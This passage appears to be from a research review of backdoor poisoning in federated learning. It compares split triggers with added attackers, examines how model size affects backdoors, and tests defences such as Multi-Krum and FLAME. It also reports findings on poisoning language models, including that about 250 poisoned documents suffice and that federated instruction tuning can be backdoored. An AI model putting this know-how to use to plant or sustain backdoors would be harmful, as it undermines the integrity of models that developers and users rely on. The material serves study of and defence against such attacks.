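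Architecture often changes too. A convolutional network processes small neighbourhoods of an image and gradually combines the results, while a vision transformer divides the image into patches and can combine information from all of them from the first layer. Two such networks could respond differently to the same four bars even with equal numbers of parameters. A fair test of size would therefore use wider or narrower versions of one network and keep the images, trigger, clients and attackers the same.

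### Dilution and spare capacity

Larger models might resist small triggers better because a small trigger's weak signal would have less influence in a model with many other features to rely on. Larger models also tend to train on more data, so a given number of poisoned examples makes up a smaller share of it. The opposing argument is that a larger model has more capacity than its ordinary task requires and can use the surplus to store a backdoor.

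*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) gives the second argument a mathematical form. It defines memorization capacity as, roughly, the number of additional, irrelevant sets of inputs that a type of model can memorize while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly. A successful backdoor attack exists if and only if this capacity is above zero for inputs with the attacker's trigger, and a capacity of k allows k backdoors with different triggers at once. But a model with a higher capacity doesn't necessarily learn any one backdoor faster, and the theory doesn't cover averaging or forgetting.

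A theorem in *Attack of the Tails* shows how wider layers could help an attacker. Suppose the attacker changes the weights of one layer by Δ. For each ordinary input vector x to that layer, Δx should be zero, so that the model's answer stays the same. For each backdoor input, Δx should be the shift that produces the attacker's label. If small perturbations can already fool the model, such a Δ exists whenever the layer's input vectors for all these examples are linearly independent, which requires at least as many input dimensions as examples. A layer with 512 input dimensions is far too narrow to meet this condition for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Real backdoors need far less width, however, because they can slightly change the model's answers to ordinary inputs.

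### Wider and narrower versions of one network

*Attack of the Tails* also includes one of the few federated experiments that changed a network's size while keeping its design and task the same. The experiment trained VGG-9, a nine-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 200 clients, ten per round. The standard version has about 9.2 million parameters, going by the published layer sizes. Halving the width of every layer leaves about 2.3 million, because a layer's parameter count depends on both its input and output widths. The backdoor was harder to plant in this thin network than in a wide one.

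The same experiment on tweets, with 1,948 clients, varied the size of a recurrent network, which reads text word by word. The network represented each of 135,071 words by a list of 25, 50, 100 or 200 numbers, so it had between about 3.4 million and 27 million parameters for words. Backdoors were easy to plant when the lists had 100 or more numbers, and harder when they had fewer.

Those extra word parameters may be especially useful to an attacker. The backdoor made the model label positive tweets about a film director as negative. Few honest clients would have had his name in their data, so their training would seldom have overwritten the backdoor, as with the rare trigger sentences in the 2018 experiments. Image networks have no such parameters set aside for a rare pattern, although *Attack of the Tails* found that size had the same effect in them.

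The results fit spare capacity better than dilution, with two reservations. The smaller networks were also worse at their ordinary tasks, so they may have been poor learners in general. The image backdoor, which made the model label photos of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, did not use a small trigger, because it involved the colours and shape of a whole aircraft.

Lachnit and Karame come closer to the original question because they tested FCBA, whose trigger is a few small bars. They ran it on MobileNetV2, which has 3.5 million parameters, and on a VGG network with about 20 million. At one learning rate, the backdoor was more accurate and lasted longer on the larger network, which they attribute to its greater capacity. But the two networks also differ in design, and the honest clients' learning rate can strongly affect a backdoor, so a result at one learning rate is only suggestive.

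### When the larger network was harder to backdoor

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, report a result that seems to favour dilution. Their attack builds on the earlier fractal triggers. They tested it with 100 clients, ten selected at random each round, and measured how much of the data the attacker had to poison to reach an ASR of 85% on CIFAR-10. The paper does not give the networks' sizes, so the table uses the sizes of the standard ImageNet versions.

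| Network | Standard size, parameters | How it processes an image | Poisoning needed for 85% ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 8 million | convolution, each layer reuses earlier ones | 5% |
| ResNet-18 | 12 million | convolution, with shortcuts past some layers | 5% |
| ViT-Base | 86 million | patches that draw on one another | about 12% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | convolution, one layer after another | well above 5% |

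The two larger networks needed more poison. At a fixed ratio of 10%, ASR on ViT-Base was only 76.0%, well below that on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. (Versions of VGG-16 for small images are usually much smaller than the table's figure, because most of the standard network's parameters are in layers that process large images.)

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture rather than size. They suggest that shortcuts and reused layers carry the fractal pattern through the network, while plain stacks of layers and patch-based networks weaken it. To predict how well a network carries the pattern, they divide its sensitivity to the fractal pattern by its sensitivity to an ordinary trigger. Across the networks they tested on CIFAR-10, this ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with attack success rate (ASR).

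That correlation comes from only a few networks, and the attack itself may have contributed to it. The attack makes the pattern stronger where this ratio is higher, with a separate adjustment for overall sensitivity, so the networks may not have received equally strong triggers. An ideal test would use the same pattern at the same strength for each network.

They also repeated the experiment on ImageNet-100, a set of about 130,000 larger photos in 100 classes, and found the same ranking. They conclude that making the model larger doesn't remove the effect of architecture. However, only the residual network grew, from 18 layers to 50, while DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and ViT-Base stayed the same. The images and number of classes also changed at the same time.

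There are other reasons for caution. The fractal pattern spreads over the image instead of occupying a small patch. Lian and colleagues note that the paper does not report what share of clients were malicious. Its conclusion also describes a different attack, with edge-based triggers, and gives an ASR of 94.5% on CIFAR-10, while the experiments report 89.2% on ResNet-18 at 5% poisoning.

### Language models up to 13 billion parameters

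*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of model size. The researchers trained language models from scratch on data held in one place, rather than through federated learning, and planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a certain string of text.

They trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount of data. They ran each setting three times, for a total of 72 models.

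| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text, a standard measure of how unpredictable text is. They considered an increase of 50 enough for a noticeable effect, and every model poisoned with 250 or 500 documents ended above 200.

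So a 22-fold fall in the poisoned share made little difference. Souly and colleagues reason that if extra clean data weakens a backdoor at all, larger models must learn the backdoor more efficiently to compensate. They cite a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues that found larger models more susceptible to poisoning. But the extra clean data may have barely weakened the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues varied the clean data at a fixed model size, the backdoor was about equally effective, as it was when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples. The study is therefore strong evidence against dilution in centralised training, but weaker evidence that model size itself helps the attacker.

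The 250-example result comes from centralised training, where every poisoned document directly affects a training step. In a federation, a poisoned example's effect also depends on client selection and averaging, so the result does not show that 250 would be enough there. The number of clients needed to deliver the examples can grow even if the number of examples stays constant. Each trigger also came with 400 to 900 random tokens, which gave the model a strong signal to learn from.

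How the poison was spread over training also mattered. In tests on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, attacks needed more poisoned examples when many of them arrived in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. Similarly, spreading the poison over more rounds helped in Liu and colleagues' tests of DBA. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-model backdoors.

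### Federated tuning of large language models

In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) planted backdoors in much larger federated models than those in the image experiments. Instruction tuning trains an existing language model on examples of questions and good answers. They tuned Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, which have about seven billion parameters each, across ten clients for 100 rounds.

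The attacker planted poisoned examples in public or crowd-sourced data that clients, all of them honest, later used. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a rare string such as "cf". When poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data and every client had some, the attack success rate was between 92.8% and 99.5% across both models, both triggers and two sets of questions. It was above 70% when only 2% of the data was poisoned, and levelled off near 95% once about 6% was poisoned.

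Concentrating the poison in fewer clients worked less well. With a poison ratio of 10%, ASR was below 1% when one client in ten had poisoned data and rose above 60% when four did. It isn't entirely clear whether that 10% refers to each affected client's data or to all the training data. With four affected clients, the poisoned share of all the data would be 4% in the first case and 10% in the second. Either way, 2% spread over all ten clients produced a higher ASR than the lowest ASR reported for four.

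Zhao and colleagues explain this by comparing the backdoor to a weak signal that many clients send at once. As in CollaPois, the updates point in roughly the same direction and reinforce one another. They measured the ratio of the part of the averaged update that points in the backdoor direction to the rest of the update. This ratio rose almost linearly until half the clients were affected, then fell, which they attribute to having too few clean clients left to estimate the backdoor direction reliably. Their explanation suggests that a weak signal can survive in a very large model if enough clients send it. However, both models were the same size, so the experiment doesn't show whether size made this easier or harder.

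The clients also trained far fewer than the model's seven billion parameters. They used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains small added matrices, and the server averaged only these additions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in Llama-2-7B, LoRA at the study's rank of 4 trains 32,768 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A simple backdoor evidently needs very few trainable parameters, at least when the model has already been trained on language.

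More complex backdoors may need more trainable capacity. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tested an attack by the server itself on two models with about eight billion parameters. The attack was weaker at LoRA rank 512 than at higher ranks or when all the parameters were trained, which the paper attributes partly to a reduced capacity to absorb the backdoor. The lower rank also made training slower and harder, so capacity may not fully explain the weaker results. Still, the comparison varies trainable capacity while keeping the original model fixed, and its results agree with those from narrower image networks.

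The number of attackers can greatly affect a backdoor's success rate even when the model stays the same. In *FedGraph* (2026), a paper on defending federated language models, a backdoor under plain averaging had an attack success rate of 13.3% with one compromised client, 15.3% with two and 72.6% with three. If a study compared a small model attacked by two clients with a large one attacked by three, the extra client alone could make the large model look far more vulnerable.

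## More attackers or a split trigger: the controlled comparison of 2026

Attacks that split the trigger usually also use more attackers, so comparing them with a single attacker cannot show which change made the backdoor stronger. In a 2026 preprint, Lian and colleagues separated the two effects by giving the same four attackers either the complete trigger or one piece each. In their simulations of 100 clients, adding attackers always raised the attack success rate, while splitting the trigger usually changed it much less. Whether splitting helped or hurt depended on where the pieces sat in the image and how long the malicious clients trained.

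### What earlier studies had compared

Lian and colleagues searched three research databases up to 5 November 2026 and followed citations to find more papers. None of the 19 attack studies they reviewed compared a split trigger with a complete one used by the same attackers. The DBA paper compared four attackers with one, and the FCBA paper compared 14 with four. The paper on SSRDBA, whose clients hold overlapping pieces, matched trigger size rather than the number of attackers, so on CIFAR-10 DBA had 16 attackers and SSRDBA had nine. A study of backdoors in graph data, such as networks of linked molecules or people, compared two or three attackers with one.

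The BackFed benchmark, which is not among the nineteen, came closer. Dao and colleagues gave both triggers the same share of attackers and found the split one weaker. They did not also test a lone attacker, so their comparison does not measure how much the extra attackers contribute.

Papers that use DBA to test a defence, or compare it with a new attack, often leave out details needed to interpret the DBA results. Of fifteen such papers that Lian and colleagues checked, four do not state how many clients carried out DBA, and eight do not state whether the server selected those clients at random or the experimenters forced them into the rounds. Both choices change how many malicious updates reach the model.

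### The four arms of the experiment

The main experiment has four versions, or arms. The trigger is DBA's four white bars in the upper left corner of the image. The table shows the arms for CIFAR-10, where each bar covers six pixels.

| Arm | Attackers | What each attacker trains on | Trigger pixels per poisoned photo | Expected malicious updates in 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | the complete trigger | 24 | 20 |
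| B | 4 | the complete trigger | 24 | 80 |
| C | 4 | one piece | 6 | 80 |
| D | 4 | two neighbouring pieces | 12 | 80 |

The ASR of arm B minus that of arm A (B − A) measures the total effect of adding three attackers, including the effects of their updates, their poisoned images and their weight in the average. C − B measures the effect of splitting the trigger, and D − C measures the effect of letting the pieces overlap.

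In each round, the server picks ten of the 100 clients at random and takes a plain average of their updates. The attackers do not scale their updates. They start from a model trained by honest clients and stay for 200 rounds, and then honest training continues without them for 100 more. In arm A, the other three clients that the attacker could have controlled train honestly.

Each arm ran with five seeds. A seed is the starting number for a computer's random choices, so arms that share a seed also share the division of the data and the clients picked in every round. That removes much of the luck from the comparison. For example, if the server happens to pick an attacker in the last round before the attack ends, it does so in all three of arms B, C and D.

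The preprint reports 875 runs, of which 20 stopped early and one produced unusable results. Many of the runs test defences or later additions to the design. The core comparison uses 240 runs without defences, covering every combination of four arms, five seeds, six pairings of dataset and network, and two ways of selecting the attackers.

### Matching updates or matching pixels

The attackers in arms B and C send the same number of updates, with the same weight, trained on the same number of poisoned images. But arm C uses only a quarter as many trigger pixels, because each poisoned image carries one of the trigger's four pieces. Lian and colleagues therefore added a version of arm B in which the attackers put the complete trigger on a quarter as many images. The numbers below are for one training batch on Fashion-MNIST, where a bar covers four pixels.

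| Batch of 64 images | Poisoned images | Trigger pixels per image | Trigger pixels in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete trigger (B) | 20 | 16 | 320 |
| One piece (C) | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Complete trigger on fewer images | 5 | 16 | 80 |

A split trigger puts a quarter as many pixels in each poisoned image as the whole trigger does, so a comparison of the two attacks can match the number of poisoned images or the total number of trigger pixels, but not both. To match the pixels, the split attack has to poison four times as many images. The DBA and FCBA papers matched pixels.

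Matching updates is more useful for judging a real threat. An attacker who controls four clients can, within limits, poison as many of those clients' images as they like, so pixels are not scarce. It is much harder to change the number of clients or how often the server picks them. Matching pixels tests only whether a given amount of trigger works better in pieces.

### Four attackers against one on CIFAR-10

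With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average ASR of the complete trigger was as follows.

| Arm | When the attack ends | After 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A: one attacker, complete trigger | 51.5% | 17.2% |
| B: four attackers, complete trigger | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| C: four attackers, one piece each | 86.4% | 43.6% |
| D: four attackers, overlapping pairs | 88.4% | 56.6% |

Adding three attackers with the same trigger raised the result by 35.5 points at the end of the attack and 36.0 points after 100 honest rounds. Splitting the trigger then lowered the average by 0.6 points at the end of the attack, which is effectively no change, since individual seeds ranged from 5.4 points worse to 4.3 points better. After the honest rounds, the average drop was 9.6 points, but seeds again varied widely, from 26.2 points worse to 4.3 points better.

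The four attackers did better without the split trigger (arm B) than with it (arm C). A researcher who ran only arms A and C, as in the 2020 design, would naturally credit the split for arm C's 26.4-point lead over arm A after 100 honest rounds.

Clean accuracy was about 86% in these tests, so ordinary mistakes could account for an ASR of at most about 16%. The results with four attackers are far above that level, but the single attacker's remaining 17.2% is only slightly above it, so its backdoor may have almost disappeared.

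The split trigger looks somewhat better when both attacks use the same total number of trigger pixels. Against attackers who put the complete trigger on a quarter as many photos, it led by 5.8 points at the end of the attack, and it led in every seed. After 100 honest rounds, it trailed by an average of 1.5 points, though it still led in some seeds.

Overlapping pairs kept a slightly higher ASR than the complete trigger while using half as many pixels in each photo. This advantage extended beyond ResNet-18, with the pairs averaging a higher ASR in 19 of the main experiment's 24 comparisons, though often by only a point or two. Overlapping pairs performed best overall among the three ways of giving four attackers closely spaced bars.

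### The other datasets and networks

The comparison ran the same arms on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, in which every pixel feeds into every unit of the first layer. It also tested a second network, VGG-11, on CIFAR-10. The table gives the differences in percentage points under random selection.

| Dataset and network | B − A, attack ends | B − A, 100 rounds later | C − B, attack ends | C − B, 100 rounds later |
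|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | +12.6 | +15.9 | +0.7 | +2.5 |
| MNIST, convolutional | +50.5 | +48.9 | −56.1 | −38.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | +33.9 | +33.8 | +1.6 | +2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | +64.6 | +60.3 | −53.8 | −54.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +35.5 | +36.0 | −0.6 | −9.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | +34.8 | +37.1 | −5.7 | −16.5 |

Adding attackers raised ASR in every seed of all 30 comparisons that Lian and colleagues made. Averaged over seeds, the gains ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 points. The largest came from a later test with 14 attackers; with four attackers, the largest average gain was 64.6 points. The smallest came on MNIST with the fully connected network, where a single attacker already reached about 92%, leaving little room to improve.

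Splitting the trigger gave a small gain on the fully connected networks, a small loss on CIFAR-10 and a very large loss on the small convolutional networks. On MNIST, that loss outweighed the benefit of the extra attackers. Four clients with one piece each had a success rate of 36.0% at the end of the attack, below the 41.5% that one client achieved alone with the complete trigger.

### Why the small networks reversed

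The 36.0% is an average of successes and failures, with few results in between. When the split trigger worked on MNIST, it worked about as well as the complete one, but results in individual seeds ranged from 95.1 points behind the complete trigger to 2.2 points ahead.

Lian and colleagues traced most of the failures to the malicious clients training too briefly. Before the experiment, they had tested two, four and six passes over each attacker's data and picked the smallest number that gave the complete trigger an ASR of 90%. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, that number was two, which was enough for the complete trigger but too few for a client learning from a single four-pixel bar.

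They later repeated the comparison with longer training. These are the values of C − B after 100 honest rounds.

| Network | Two passes | Four passes | Six passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | −38.3 | −2.4 | +8.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | −54.0 | +0.7 | +4.9 |

The split trigger did better on average with six passes, the best setting for both attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, it was ahead in every seed, by 0.5 to 16.7 points. The MNIST result is much less certain because the split trigger ranged from 21.9 points behind to 21.3 points ahead across seeds.

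The amount of trigger in each image also mattered. On Fashion-MNIST with two passes, putting the complete trigger on a quarter as many images lowered its success by 23.6 points at the end of the attack. It still beat the split trigger by 30.2 points, so having fewer trigger pixels explains a little under half of the original 53.8-point gap.

The problem did not arise on CIFAR-10, largely by chance. The complete trigger never reached 90% there, whatever the number of passes (six gave 83.8%), so the researchers used the longest training, which also gave the model time to learn the pieces.

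Short training might also explain why the split trigger failed completely on FEMNIST in BackFed. There, Dao and colleagues used LeNet, another small convolutional network, on images much like those of MNIST. A rerun with more local training would show whether the model had failed to learn the pieces of the trigger.

The main conclusion, that splitting the trigger mattered much less than the number of attackers, applies only when both attacks had suitable training. If an attacker split the trigger but copied the training settings of a complete-trigger attack, the backdoor could fail completely.

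### Attackers who arrive together

Dao and colleagues attribute DBA's weakness under random selection to attackers no longer taking part in the same rounds. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) had already called a fixed number of attackers per round unrealistic, since a server cannot tell malicious clients from honest ones. With clients selected at random, DBA failed in that paper's Tiny ImageNet experiments even without a defence. But random selection also greatly reduced the proportion of malicious clients in each round, so having fewer malicious updates could explain the failure.

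Lian and colleagues ran two versions, one with random selection over 200 rounds and one in which all four attackers joined every round for 20 rounds. They kept the number of updates from the four attackers at about 80 in both. The table gives C − B after 100 honest rounds.

| Dataset and network | Random selection, 200 rounds | All four together, 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | +2.5 | +4.8 |
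| MNIST, convolutional | −38.3 | −6.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | +2.1 | +12.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | −54.0 | −21.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −9.6 | −6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −16.5 | −7.7 |

In all six cases, the split trigger did better relative to the complete one when the attackers participated together than when they were selected at random, which fits Dao and colleagues' explanation. On ResNet-18, though, the gap shrank only because both backdoors had faded further. After the concentrated attack, the complete trigger kept 32.0% and the split trigger 26.0%, or about 81% as much, compared with 82% under random selection. Joint participation therefore seems to help split triggers on small convolutional networks but do little for them on ResNet-18, where BackFed found a gap of about 20 points.

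The concentrated attack also produced a stronger but less persistent backdoor. On ResNet-18, the complete trigger's ASR reached 92.0% by the end, five points higher than with random selection, but after 100 honest rounds it was 21 points lower. Irregular selection can make a backdoor harder to plant but more durable, provided the attackers get the same number of turns. A fixed group of attackers would get fewer turns in a larger federation.

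### Repeating the single-shot result of 2020

DBA's reputation for persistence rests on its single-shot test. Lian and colleagues ran a version of that test on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Groups of attackers sent their updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, each scaled for full model replacement, while an attacker working alone sent its update in round 7.

Every attack reached an ASR of 90% to 98% after the last injection. After 100 honest rounds, four attackers with one piece of the trigger each kept 8.5 points more than the single attacker, which reproduces the advantage that Xie and colleagues reported. But four attackers with the complete trigger kept 22.8 points more than the single attacker. Both differences are averages over four seeds, because the single attacker's run failed in the fifth.

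In another version, one client injected the complete trigger four times. The four clients who used the complete trigger beat this lone client by 6.1 points and the split attack by 12.8, so the lone client beat the split attack by about 6.7 points. Lian and colleagues conclude that DBA's advantage comes from making four injections rather than from splitting the trigger into four pieces.

This is convincing for CIFAR-10, but the large gap reported in 2020 was on MNIST, and nobody has repeated that test with all four attackers using the complete trigger. The replication also used a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1 for honest clients, which probably slowed forgetting for every attack.

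The lone client's success depends on getting four turns. An experimenter can grant them in a simulation, but under random selection from 100 clients, one client needs 40 rounds on average to get four turns, while four clients together need ten. Attackers ordinarily get more injections by controlling more clients. This gives distributed attacks a real advantage, but it does not require splitting the trigger.

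A better training method did not make up for having only one attacker either. Lian and colleagues gave the single attacker a version of Neurotoxin, a 2022 method that makes backdoors last longer by avoiding the parameters that honest training changes most. On ResNet-18, this attacker was 8.3 points below an ordinary single attacker when the attack ended, and still 3.8 points behind after 100 rounds of honest training. They caution that their adaptation may be weaker than the original, so this result is only weak evidence against durable single-client attacks.

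### Fourteen attackers with FCBA's combinations

FCBA's lead over DBA could also have come from its extra attackers. Lian and colleagues compared 14 attackers who all used the complete trigger with 14 who each used one of FCBA's combinations of trigger pieces. They also ran a single attacker with the same client selection. The attackers did not scale their updates, so the comparison tests FCBA's way of dividing the trigger rather than its original single-shot attack.

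| Difference in ASR | CIFAR-10, attack ends | CIFAR-10, 100 rounds later | Fashion-MNIST, attack ends | Fashion-MNIST, 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 attackers instead of one, complete trigger | +48.7 | +58.2 | +74.5 | +83.4 |
| Combinations instead of the complete trigger, 14 attackers | +1.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 | +1.9 |

FCBA's combinations help a little. They beat the complete trigger in every seed, even though they averaged half as many trigger pixels per image. Halving the complete trigger's poisoned images to match the pixels left the result almost unchanged, at 2.5 and 8.8 points on CIFAR-10.

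Lian and colleagues describe the gain as an order of magnitude smaller than the effect of the added attackers. That holds at the end of the attack, but after 100 honest rounds on CIFAR-10 the gain is about a sixth of the attackers' effect. On Fashion-MNIST, the complete trigger may also have had little room to improve. In one seed, the ASR with 14 attackers was 98.2 points higher than with one, so it must have been at least 98.2%.

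These numbers also give a rough estimate of what an attacker loses by going back from FCBA to DBA, a change that Feng and colleagues warn may weaken the backdoor. With a trigger split into four pieces, this means dropping from 14 attackers to four and from combinations to single pieces. The table splits the change into steps for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The middle row is the gain with 14 attackers minus the gain with four, and is approximate because the two sets of runs selected different clients.

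| Step | Loss when the attack ends | Loss after 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|
| From combinations to the complete trigger, 14 attackers | 1.0 | 9.1 |
| From 14 attackers to four, complete trigger | about 13 | about 22 |
| From the complete trigger to single pieces, four attackers | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| Total | about 15 | about 41 |

At the end of the attack, nearly all of the loss comes from having ten fewer attackers. After 100 honest rounds, having fewer attackers accounts for only a little over half of the loss. Feng and colleagues' warning is therefore plausible for persistence, at least with 100 clients. But an attacker with four clients could avoid most of the loss from the simpler pieces by using the complete trigger or overlapping pairs instead.

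### Pieces placed far apart

DBA's four bars normally sit two or three pixels apart. When Lian and colleagues moved the bars farther apart, the split trigger overtook the complete one. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, C − B after 100 honest rounds rose from −9.6 points with the usual layout to +3.8 with the bars eight pixels apart and +16.6 with one bar in each corner.

Almost all of the change came from the split attack, as the ASRs after 100 honest rounds show.

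| Four attackers, CIFAR-10 | Bars close together | One bar in each corner |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trigger | 53.2% | 55.5% |
| One piece each | 43.6% | 72.1% |

This is the strongest evidence in the experiment that splitting itself can help. The corner pieces beat the complete trigger in every seed, and their lead grew from 7.1 points at the end of the attack to 16.6 after honest training. That final lead is a little under half of what three extra attackers had added with the usual layout, so it would matter to an attacker who controls only four clients.

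The result held in several other settings.

| Corner layout, C − B | When the attack ends | After 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +7.1 | +16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | +5.8 | +10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale, ResNet-18 | +6.8 | +18.5 |
| GTSRB traffic signs, ResNet-18 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

With the bars close together, the split trigger had trailed the complete trigger in all four cases after the honest rounds. The results for Fashion-MNIST on ResNet-18 were too close to separate the layouts, because every version exceeded 99%. On the small convolutional networks, with two passes of malicious training, the corner pieces were about 63 points behind the complete trigger when the attack ended. The researchers did not try longer training there, although it had removed most of the loss with the usual layout.

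Xie and colleagues had found that DBA performed poorly with its pieces in the corners. They used scaled single-shot updates, whereas the corner tests of 2026 used ordinary updates over 200 rounds, so both results may be right. Repeated updates give the model many chances to learn each corner, while a single-shot client has only one update to inject its piece. Xie and colleagues also varied the gap only for the split trigger, so their result does not show whether a complete trigger in the corners would have done better.

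The cause of the corner advantage is still unclear. Moving the bars to the corners puts them further apart and closer to the edges, and Lian and colleagues did not test these two changes separately. Edges could matter, since in the 2020 tests honest training erased a trigger sooner from the middle of an image than from a corner. But the usual layout is already in a corner, and the complete trigger gained only 2.3 points from the move. The distance between the bars therefore seems the more likely cause, and the result with bars eight pixels apart also supports this.

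### Five seeds and 100 clients

Five seeds are few for results this variable. If neither attack had an advantage, the same one would win on all five seeds 6.25% of the time, just above the conventional 5% threshold. The evidence on added attackers is much stronger because all five seeds produced the same winner in each of the 30 comparisons, though the comparisons are not independent. The corner result is based on fewer comparisons. Results such as the 8.7 points on MNIST, where the winner varies by seed, are only weak evidence.

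Lian and colleagues planned the main comparison and fixed its settings before running the five seeds. They designed the corner layouts, the longer training, the single-shot replication and the test with 14 attackers after seeing the main results, and they label these exploratory. This matters most for the corner layouts, because they chose a new layout after finding that splitting the trigger gave no benefit with the standard one. They also tuned the malicious training for arm B but never retuned it for arm A, so a better-tuned single attacker might have narrowed the gap.

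The experiment used only small image patches as triggers and did not vary the size of the complete trigger, so it cannot show whether a small trigger loses more effectiveness than a large one when attackers become scarce.

No run had more than 100 clients, but the odds of being selected give some idea of what would happen in a larger federation. With 400 clients and ten selected per round, four attackers would send about 20 updates in 200 rounds, the same number that arm A's single attacker sends among 100 clients. If success depends on the number of updates, the success rate of four attackers with the complete trigger would fall from about 87% to about 52% as the federation grew from 100 clients to 400, even with the same trigger. The real figure could be higher, because four clients have more varied data than one. Attackers who each use one piece of the trigger might lose more, since each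 piece would reach the model only about five times.

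## What a split trigger leaves in the model and how defences perform

Four attackers who each use one piece of a trigger, with the pieces placed close together, do about as well on CIFAR-10 as four who each use the complete trigger, at least until the attack stops. But their backdoor differs in that one piece alone is usually enough to activate it, so testing a defence only on the complete trigger could miss a piece that still works.

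### What a model learns from single pieces

Lian and colleagues tested their models on every combination of the four bars. For each model, they divided the ASR of the best single bar by the ASR of the complete trigger. A ratio near 1 means the other three bars add little.

| What each of the four attackers trained on | Median ratio | Models in which one bar alone reached 80% ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trigger | 0.19 | 0 of 60 |
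| Overlapping pairs | 0.62 | 5 of 60 |
| One piece | 0.86 | 19 of 60 |

(The ratios leave out models in which the complete trigger had an ASR below 50%.)

In the models trained on single pieces, the complete trigger beat the best bar by a median of 13 points, compared with 76 points in the models trained on the complete trigger. This fits the training data in a split attack, where every poisoned photo pairs one bar with the label "bird" and nothing trains the model to require the other three. The model learns to link each bar to the label separately, so the attacker may be able to use a single bar, a quarter of the planned trigger.

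Lian and colleagues also checked whether any model needed the whole trigger, meaning that all four bars together reached 80% ASR and no smaller combination exceeded 20%. None did, including the models trained on the complete trigger. In many of those models a single bar had very little effect, so some combination of two or three bars must have exceeded 20%.

### Pieces of a graph

Xu, Koffas and Picek (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat*, had already seen single pieces of a split trigger work alone in federated graph networks. These networks classify structures such as molecules, represented as nodes joined by links. Each piece of the trigger was a small, densely linked cluster. The attacker picked random nodes in a training graph and replaced the links among them with those of the cluster. In the main experiments, two or three of five clients were malicious, each with its own cluster. One cluster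 usually worked about as well as all of them together.

More surprisingly, single clusters could also match the complete trigger when one attacker had trained on the complete trigger. Xu and colleagues found the same behaviour in the attacker's own model before the server averaged it, so averaging was not the cause. They point to distance as the explanation, since the bars of an image trigger sit within three pixels of one another and a network can learn them as one pattern, whereas the clusters are placed on random nodes.

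The image experiments support this explanation only modestly. Among the models that Lian and colleagues trained on the complete trigger, the best single bar had an ASR of about 33% when the bars were in the corners and 21% when they were close together. These figures were measured after brief fine-tuning, which barely affected the complete trigger's ASR of about 86%. Distance seems to make single pieces more effective, but not nearly enough to match the graph result.

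The clusters may also have been too similar to count as separate pieces. Xu and colleagues generated all of them by the same random process, with about 80% of the possible links present, far denser than a typical molecule. A model that had learned to react to any dense cluster would respond to each piece, however far apart they were.

### Filtering updates during training

Lian and colleagues tested four defences that act on updates as they reach the server. Multi-Krum measures each update's squared distance from its nearest neighbours and averages only the updates with the smallest distances, here eight of the ten. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) groups updates by direction, drops those that don't fit, shrinks unusually large ones and adds noise. In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server computes its own update from a small clean dataset, gives more weight to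 updates that point in a similar direction, and rescales them all to the same length. Clipping with noise shrinks any update above a set length and adds random noise to weaken what remains of the backdoor.

The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the end of the attack. The clean accuracy is for the models attacked with the complete trigger.

| Defence | ASR, complete trigger | ASR, one piece each | Clean accuracy | Malicious updates admitted, complete trigger | Malicious updates admitted, one piece each |
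|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 86.4% | about 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 84.5% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 81.5% | 21.8% | 16.6% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 86.5% | 63.5% | 58.2% |
| Clipping with noise | 71.5% | 60.7% | 86.6% | 100% | 100% |

The split trigger had a lower ASR than the whole trigger under all four defences, and fewer of its updates got past the three that can reject updates. DBA's reputation for being harder to detect comes from comparing four attackers with one, which is also the flaw in the claims about its strength.

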